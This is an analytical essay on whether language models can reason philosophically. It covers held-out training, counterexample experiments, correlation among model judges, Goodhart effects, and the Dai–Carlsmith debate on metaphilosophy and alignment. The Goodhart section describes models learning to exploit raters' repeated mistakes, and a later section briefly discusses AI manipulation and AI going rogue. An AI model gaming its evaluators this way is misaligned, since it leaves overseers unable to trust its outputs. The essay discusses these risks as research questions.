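### Training with a debate held out

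Developers could also train a model on everything except one philosopher or debate. They might remove all discussion of the experience machine, including textbooks and blog posts, and then ask the model whether pleasure is the only thing valuable in itself. If the model came up with a similar thought experiment, it couldn't be repeating Nozick or his commentators. But finding every trace of a famous debate would be hard, and pre-training a large model is expensive.

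Holding examples out of training is easier in small, formal settings. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb next to each other. These models could still make the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them, so they had learned something more general than the examples.

Jiang and Zhai's results show that the training method can matter a great deal. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on ordering problems but held out the words "in front of" and "behind". With supervised fine-tuning, the model got every problem right for the relations it had practised but hardly improved on the held-out one, which shows that a model can score perfectly on practised material and have almost no ability to go beyond it. With reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the original versions of problems using twelve held-out relations rose from 61% to 88%. The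 two methods also used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

Scientific argument is closer to philosophy. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, found that even frontier models struggled with tasks such as writing rebuttals. They then trained small models on the steps of scientific argument, and the improvement carried over to conversational settings that the training hadn't included. This transfer is encouraging, but it is much smaller than transfer to a new debate would be.

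### Mistakes that experts have missed

Imitation would help a model least in finding a mistake that experts have overlooked but would recognize once it was pointed out. The model couldn't copy the objection from their writing, and the experts could judge the objection by its content rather than its style. Researchers would also have to count mistaken objections, because a model that objects to everything will find some real mistakes.

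In a related experiment, Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had one copy of a model look for a counterexample to a short definition and another copy repair the definition, over many rounds. One chain included the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". Claude Opus 4.5 and all five human raters accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. They all rejected an objection to defining neighbours as people who live close by. The objection described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside.

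The human raters, who were the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, accepted an average of 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. The human raters often disagreed with one another, but using Opus as the only grader would have almost doubled the model's acceptance rate.

Even by Opus's own ratings, the counterexamples got worse. In the chains that used only Opus, 69% of the first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round to the tenth were. One explanation is that Opus may have been recalling the early counterexamples, since the opening definitions are simple enough to resemble ones that philosophers have already attacked, while the repaired ones are new. The decline could also happen because good repairs leave fewer flaws to find. But in longer chains that mixed three models, the definitions grew from 11 words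 to 95 while their rated accuracy stopped improving after two rounds, so better definitions probably aren't the whole explanation. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have philosophers play the game, so we don't know how quickly people's counterexamples would have got worse.

### The dispute over shallow pattern matching

Millière and Buckner distinguish two sceptical views of language models. The cruder view is that models only repeat what they have read, like the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a giant database. This is false, since models produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The more sophisticated view is that models interpolate, succeeding on problems similar enough to their training examples but becoming unreliable on very different ones.

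This second view seriously challenges claims of philosophical competence, because that competence includes reasoning about new problems. The altered riddles support this view. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a reason to distrust good scores on ordinary exams. These exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns, so someone who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has probably understood the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly without understanding.

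A model's written explanation may not show whether it has learned philosophical competence. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is correct, and that models have even improved after training on nonsensical steps. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

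A more radical objection is that nobody can benchmark ethics at all. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that philosophers use dilemmas to bring out intuitions and the differences between cases, so scoring a model against popular verdicts misuses the dilemmas. This is a good objection to treating survey answers as correct. It doesn't apply to questions about what evidential decision theory recommends, and it has less force when experts judge whether an objection addresses the argument it criticises.

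On the other side, Millière and Buckner reject what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Predicting text well may require other abilities, and fine-tuning then trains the model for further purposes. They describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained a model to trace variables through simple programs. If a program sets a to 5 and b to a, the model has to work out that b is 5. The model first used shortcuts tied to particular content, but later learned a general procedure that worked for any variables and values. So this kind of training can turn pattern matching into something much closer to following a rule.

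That model was trained on a formal task, and it is less clear what happens in ordinary language models. Other researchers found a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but the models' world knowledge could override it when a valid conclusion was hard to believe. Something similar may have happened when Claude Opus 4 evaluated the Aunt Dahlia argument. It identified the first premise as descriptive but still endorsed the familiar objection.

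Zhu and Lazar defend a more favourable view of models' moral reasoning. In the sample they checked, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. By their count, 44% of the philosophers' scoring criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by about 18 points. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore due to faulty criteria. The models' extra points are weaker evidence, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were missing from which list, and its own lists had by far the biggest advantage.

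Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI systems could become philosophically competent by default, since whatever lets people know philosophical truths "can plausibly be mimicked". Carlsmith expects this to happen in advanced systems. Models' scores for rating objections have risen steadily, which fits this prediction. But one essay, quoted in a reader's comment on Forethought, concedes that good reasoning may work differently in subjects where answers can be checked than in subjects where they can't. If so, progress in mathematics is weaker evidence of progress in philosophy.

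Millière and Buckner conclude that whether models reason depends partly on what we mean by reasoning. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to justify it. On that view, a model probably needs beliefs to reason, and philosophers dispute whether models have any. If reasoning requires only general procedures that work on many contents, there is increasingly suggestive evidence that models do it. Someone who wants a model to find the flaw in an argument can mostly set aside whether it has beliefs, but needs to know whether its ability extends to arguments it hasn't seen before.

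### Don't philosophers learn by imitation too?

A defender of the models might reply that human philosophers also learn by imitation, and that we don't conclude from this that they can't do philosophy. Students read Descartes, copy the form of other people's objections, and learn from their marks which arguments their teachers accept.

The reply succeeds against the argument that models can't be competent because they learned from human text, since how someone acquired an ability doesn't settle whether they have it. The reply may also excuse some of the models' mistakes. Fascendini and colleagues mention that children often overuse a new strategy before learning when to use it, and models that look for a trick in every riddle could be at a similar stage.

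Millière and Buckner discuss the related reply that people make the same kinds of mistakes as models, yet we still say that people can reason. Both people and models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. Professional philosophers' verdicts on cases also depend on the order in which they read them. If every such mistake proved incompetence, no philosopher would be competent.

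But neither reply shows that a particular model has got beyond imitation. Some students never get beyond it, and teachers find out which ones by asking them something new. The comparison with human mistakes also works only when the mistakes are similar, and on the riddles people and models went wrong in opposite directions.

The same answer can also be better evidence of competence in a student than in a model. A student has read a small part of the literature and forgotten much of it, so if she gives a strong objection to an obscure position, she probably worked it out herself. A model may have been trained on almost everything published about that position. If imitation alone gave a student a 20% chance of passing the exam and a model an 80% chance, then by the earlier calculation, identical passing answers would raise the probability of competence from 50% to 82% for the student and to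 53% for the model.

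## What do the results teach about philosophy and about training AI to do it?

The experiments provide evidence about philosophy itself, such as whether experts share a standard for judging arguments and how much weight a consensus deserves. They also matter to developers, who can train a model to do well on anything researchers can score.

### Agreeing about arguments but not about conclusions

The experts who rated objections for Cooper and colleagues mostly gave similar scores, and in one case they largely agreed on an objection's strength while holding opposite views about its conclusion. This can happen when people start with different levels of confidence in the conclusion. Suppose two philosophers agree that an argument for free will should triple anyone's odds that free will exists. If one starts at 20% and the other at 80%, they move to 43% and 92%, so the first still thinks free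 will probably doesn't exist and the second still thinks it probably does.

A second independent argument of the same strength would raise the doubter's confidence to 69%. People who agree about arguments could therefore eventually agree about conclusions, if most of the good arguments supported the same side. Old debates usually have good arguments on both sides, which may be why philosophers can disagree for centuries without anyone reasoning badly.

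But the raters' agreement might only reflect a shared professional taste. Astrologers presumably agree fairly well about which horoscopes are competent, but their agreement isn't evidence for astrology. Cooper and colleagues' account of how their raters disagreed helps to separate the two explanations. When two raters differed near the end of the scale, say 0.01 against 0.1, discussion usually revealed a specific reason, such as a consideration one of them had missed. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for a gap of almost 0.3.

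We would expect this if philosophers had a real standard for recognising complete failures and decisive objections, but relied on something closer to taste for everything in between. Anyone can explain why the objection that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contains an "ought" fails, even to a person who found it convincing, but nobody can explain the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 in the same way.

Even the standard at the extremes has limits. Some objections simply deny a disputed claim, such as the claim that God exists, and a rater can't score these without taking a side. In other cases, the score depends on how much background a rater assumes. One position in the dataset is that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position appeals to the "person-affecting" view, roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for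 someone. The child from the deaf embryo would otherwise not have existed, so the choice isn't worse for that child. Many people find the person-affecting view intuitive, but philosophers know of serious objections to it. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against those objections, but didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

So the ratings are at best a partial standard of correctness. Researchers could test whether they track more than taste by having philosophers rate old arguments about questions that were once philosophical and have since been settled, such as whether matter consists of atoms. The arguments would have to be obscure, and the raters unable to tell which side each one supported, which would be hard to arrange. If the highly rated arguments more often supported the right answer, that would be evidence that philosophers' standards lead towards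 the truth. Without such a test, Carlsmith has a point when he says that philosophical consensus feels much less like ground truth than an empirical result does.

### How much is agreement among models worth?

All seven models in the LessWrong check took one box in Newcomb's problem, but we can't count them as seven independent opinions. We can use a standard formula to estimate how much this lack of independence can matter.

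Suppose each of n opinions has the same variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

σ² [1 + (n − 1) r] / n.

If the opinions were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The n correlated opinions are therefore as informative as N independent ones, where

N = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

Seven models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 7 / 5.8, or about 1.2 independent opinions. Adding more models would hardly help, because the number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is 1.25.

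The 0.8 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured how correlated models' mistakes are on tasks with trusted answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies to a prompt. The three most accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from different companies, yet all three chose the wrong reply 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong.

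| Judges | n | Correlation of errors | Independent judges (N) | Upper limit (1 / r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Illustration | 7 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Shared training data is the most obvious source of the correlation. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so if that text contains more good defences of one-boxing than of two-boxing, every model learns from the same lopsided sample. Shared training methods could have a similar effect.

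Nobody has proved this explanation, but Hossain and colleagues' results count against some alternatives. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three Google models were. Correcting for question difficulty made little difference to the correlations. When the researchers fine-tuned three small models with a kind of reinforcement learning, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

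Asking one model the same question many times is a good way to find out what it tends to answer, but it adds even less evidence that the answer is right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

We can't apply the formula directly to philosophical views, because measuring r, the correlation between models' errors, requires knowing which answers are errors. Researchers could borrow a value of r from decision-theory questions that have answers, but r might be higher on open questions, where there is less to move a model's answers away from its training text. The formula also covers only errors that vary between models, so averaging more opinions wouldn't remove a bias that all the models share.

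Philosophers aren't independent either, since they read the same books and learn from one another. If the 1,785 respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey had a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about ten independent opinions. Kohli's figures for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8, are higher than those for the nine models, but the answer key was human annotators' majority vote, which probably favoured the humans. Much of the value of a philosophical consensus therefore comes from people having reached it in different ways, and one more tradition that reached the same view separately could be better evidence than a thousand more philosophers from similar departments.

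### When is less disagreement a kind of progress?

Heterogeneity collapse is a fault in a simulation, because simulated philosophers ought to vary as much as real ones. It is harder to judge when a model isn't simulating anyone, or when many philosophers consult the same model and come to disagree less. Incompatible views can't all be right, so a model that reproduced the full range of opinion would reproduce the errors too. Wei Dai remarks in a reply to Carlsmith that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. The range of views in philosophy has also sometimes narrowed for the better, as when logical positivism lost nearly all its supporters.

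Opinion can also narrow for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, fine-tuning may favour the answers raters find most agreeable. One worry in an interview summarised by Forethought was that people might select against moral conclusions that seem "weird" to them and so lock in something mediocre. Condemning slavery, for example, would have seemed weird to many past societies.

One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the system can still give the losing side's arguments. Philosophers abandoned logical positivism partly because its central principle seems to fail its own test, since neither logic nor observation can verify it. A system that has converged for reasons like this should be able to give the best case for the view it rejects and explain what is wrong with it. If it can't give that case, it has lost arguments. Kim and colleagues' results on public debates suggest such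 a loss, because a typical model produced only about half of the human writers' arguments even when they asked it for diverse essays.

If arguments were causing the chatbots' opinions to converge, we would expect opinion to narrow where one side has much better arguments and stay broad where the arguments are balanced. But four of five chatbots agreed about abstract objects and about Newcomb's problem, on which philosophers are closely divided, and none of their short explanations contained a new argument. Their agreement is more likely to come from shared training than from a discovery.

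Developers could test convergence more directly by giving models different starting assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should expect several models to converge if they are getting at the truth, and that we could trust them where they did, but concedes in the same post that reflection might only make each model's views more coherent. Models that started with different assumptions would then reach different but coherent views. If they converged anyway, shared assumptions could not easily explain it, though shared methods still might.

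Dai is sceptical of relying on agreement at all. A reader of his post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing with one another and with careful humans. Dai replied that there could be classes of problems that every model fails on, and that we wouldn't test for them because we wouldn't yet know they existed.

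Models can also be used to record philosophical disagreement. For *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl had GPT-4o read 1,025 articles about the philosophy of AI and note which positions each one defended or rejected, on a scale from −1 to 1. This produced 6,059 positions and a map on which supporters and opponents of the same argument often formed neighbouring clusters. A map like this keeps unpopular views visible, unlike a single answer from a chatbot.

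### Why did the experts change their criteria?

As GPT-4.5 overtook the professors in Meng and colleagues' ratings, the participants put more weight on things the rubric had left out, such as embodied experience. On a charitable reading, they had learned something about their own standards. Until recently, hardly anyone could write a clear, well-organised page about Kant without understanding him, so philosophers could treat such a page as evidence of understanding. Once a machine can write one, it is weaker evidence, and it makes sense to look for other signs of understanding.

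Philosophers revise definitions when they find counterexamples. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. Cases like this led philosophers to look for a better account of knowledge, and few people would say they were unfairly changing the standard. A machine that met every item on a rubric without doing philosophy would likewise be a counterexample to the rubric.

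The uncharitable reading is that the participants had already decided that machines can't do philosophy and changed their criteria to protect that belief. If they would have done so whatever the model wrote, the new criteria are not evidence about the model. This reading would be more convincing if the participants didn't apply the same criteria to people. For example, philosophers accept a logician's proof without asking whether the logician has ever felt cut off from the world. To rule out this reading, philosophers could state their criteria before seeing the next model's work, then apply them to unlabelled texts by humans and machines.

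The new criteria may also have some merit. Bentham's Bulldog considers whether an AI might need to be conscious to understand consciousness, or to feel pleasure to see why it is desirable. He replies that models pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that current ones already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. A writer on Leiter Reports (2026) goes further, holding that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings. If so, we might expect models to do worse in ethics and aesthetics than in decision theory, even when readers don't know who wrote each piece.

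The same writer complains that functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, was a "dead letter" until enthusiasm for AI revived it. Functionalism makes it easier for a machine to count as having a mind, so if the writer is right, philosophers have also changed their standards in the machines' favour.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target?

A measure often stops working once people are rewarded for doing well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Each of the main measures of philosophical ability could fail this way.

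If developers rewarded a model for matching the most popular answers in the PhilPapers Survey, it could earn full marks by memorising 100 answers. The training would not require it to learn any arguments, and would penalise it for adopting a minority view in response to a good argument.

A model rewarded for passing as a particular philosopher would first learn whatever judges notice most easily. For Dennett, this would include calling David Chalmers "Dave". Once the model had copied enough of these habits, judges could no longer tell its answers from the philosopher's, and the reward would stop improving even if the reasoning was still poor. Training this way also could not make the model better than Dennett, because judges could tell that a better answer was not his.

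Consistency is even easier, since a list of stored answers would also get a perfect score for it. Training De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' small model on its own judgements made them more consistent but not better.

Expert ratings are a better target, because an expert can respond to the content of an argument. But raters make mistakes, and the more arguments a model produces, the more likely it is to produce one they overrate. Suppose the quality of a model's essays and the errors in their ratings are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. If a developer generates 100 essays and keeps the highest-rated one, its rating will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average. On average, half of that lead comes from quality and half from error. If the errors have three times the spread of the quality, only a tenth of the lead comes from quality.

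Training can make this worse, because a model can learn which mistakes raters make repeatedly. For instance, raters might overlook a missing step when the prose is confident. This is one of Dai's main worries, and he doubts that human evaluation is safe once a much more capable system is optimising against it.

Developers can avoid some of the damage by using a measure only to check a model they have trained for something else, because a score is more informative when nobody has trained the model to raise it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a measure this way, comparing models' ratings of the human-written critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset with the main rater's.

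### Does a theory of philosophy have to come first?

Mathematicians know what a proof is, so a developer can train a model on mathematics without first working out what mathematics is. Dai has argued for years that philosophy is different, and that metaphilosophy is an important unsolved problem for AI alignment. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019), he describes philosophy as what we do with confusing questions when we have no established method for answering them. He compares it to a computer that may revise its answer any number of times before settling on the right one. The computer never signals that it has finished, so we can't tell whether its current answer is final.

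Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

1. Proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
2. Evaluating the existing ones.
3. Changing how one does the first two in light of what one has learned.

Dai thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly easily. Proposing ideas is harder to learn because there are few good examples, and the changes in a philosopher's outlook are harder still because nobody can observe them directly. He sees no way, without a deeper understanding of philosophy, to be confident in the results of training a model to evaluate arguments and then searching for the ones it rates highest.

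*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators were then notoriously bad at. Both had too little good training data. But hands were easier to fix, because anyone can recognise a hand with six fingers and developers can photograph more hands. Philosophical mistakes are harder to recognise, and developers can't collect more good philosophy so easily. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which is consistent with hands being the easier problem.

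A commenter objected that this is only one case of the general problem that training can produce work that looks good without being good, and asked why philosophy should be singled out when economic policy has the same problem. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but philosophical mistakes might become permanent, for example if people used AI to lock in their present values.

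Another critic, commenting on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), called the concept hopelessly broad and suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai accepted that this was possible. Another reader thought the lack of a correct way would make the work more urgent, because people would have to choose which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating to something smarter than themselves.

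*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) gives a different reason to think no special theory is needed. Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that philosophy is a science whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from each other. If he is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. But one reply points out that mathematics has a formal account in logic and set theory, and scientific inference has imperfect ones, while philosophy has nothing similar. The post also says Dai is more likely to be right.

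Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, accepts that philosophy matters to alignment but denies that anyone has to solve metaphilosophy first. He wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. This avoids the question of whether there is one correct way to do philosophy but leaves open whose philosophy to follow. Dai objects that developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce every tradition.

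Carlsmith expects AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. His main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI would often have to decide whether some way of influencing people was manipulative, and it couldn't always settle this by asking them. The case might be too complicated to explain, or the AI might know that people would say yes if asked one way and no if asked another.

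Carlsmith thinks most philosophical mistakes are less serious because people can live with them and correct them later. He therefore suggests first building AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, then using it to help with the harder philosophical problems. Dai replies that by then AI might be better than people at almost everything except philosophy, and it might be too late to stop. Both worry most about mistakes that can't be undone, but they disagree about how many there will be and how well people could recognise them in time with AI's help.

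Bentham's Bulldog's guest essay for Forethought is the most optimistic of the three, though cautiously so. It gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One of its proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning to help produce systems that are better at philosophy than the philosophers are. These systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The proposal relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write.

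Repeated self-evaluation works only if every generation passes on its standards without a serious error. If each generation had a 95% chance of doing so, the process would succeed 60% of the time over ten generations and 36% over twenty. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought also doubts that this sort of process would work as well as it needs to.

The essay also describes Carl Shulman's plan to build several advanced AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, then trust the best one on questions whose answers can't be checked. This could make the systems' opinions less correlated, since they would at least reason differently. But according to the essay, the plan might fail in ethics, where everything might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

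### Which of their claims do the experiments bear on?

The experiments fit Dai's division of philosophical reasoning fairly well. Models' ratings of objections have moved steadily closer to the experts', as we would expect if evaluation is the easiest part to learn. Proposing ideas seems harder. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples soon got worse, even by its own ratings. None of the studies followed a model as it changed its own standards over months of reflection, so we learn almost nothing from them about the part Dai considers least observable.

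Dai also fears that philosophical ability will lag behind ability in mathematics and coding. Two results give this some support. Models score almost perfectly on decision theory but much lower on rating objections. In 2025, extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code, also made little difference to how well models judged arguments. Neither result shows that the lag is inevitable, and scores for rating objections are still rising.

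Those rising scores also support Carlsmith's view that capability will come by default. Two experiments provide evidence for his distinction between capability and disposition, since the models in both had abilities they didn't reliably use. Zhu and Lazar's models included many more of the relevant moral considerations when asked for a list than when asked for an essay, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed many of their verdicts when the same instructions appeared in a different place. But nobody has tested a model on the cases that worry Carlsmith most, in which people can't understand the situation well enough to judge the answer.

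The evidence on the first step of the escalating ladder is discouraging. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as the human raters, so a new generation of models trained on its judgements could have learned to produce bad counterexamples. Newer models may be better judges.

Researchers could test part of Shulman's plan now. They could give copies of a model different rules for weighing intuitions and simplicity, see which copy makes the best forecasts, and check whether it is also the best at rating philosophical objections. A strong link between the two skills would support the step from checkable questions to open ones, at least by the standards of the experts whose ratings were used for comparison.
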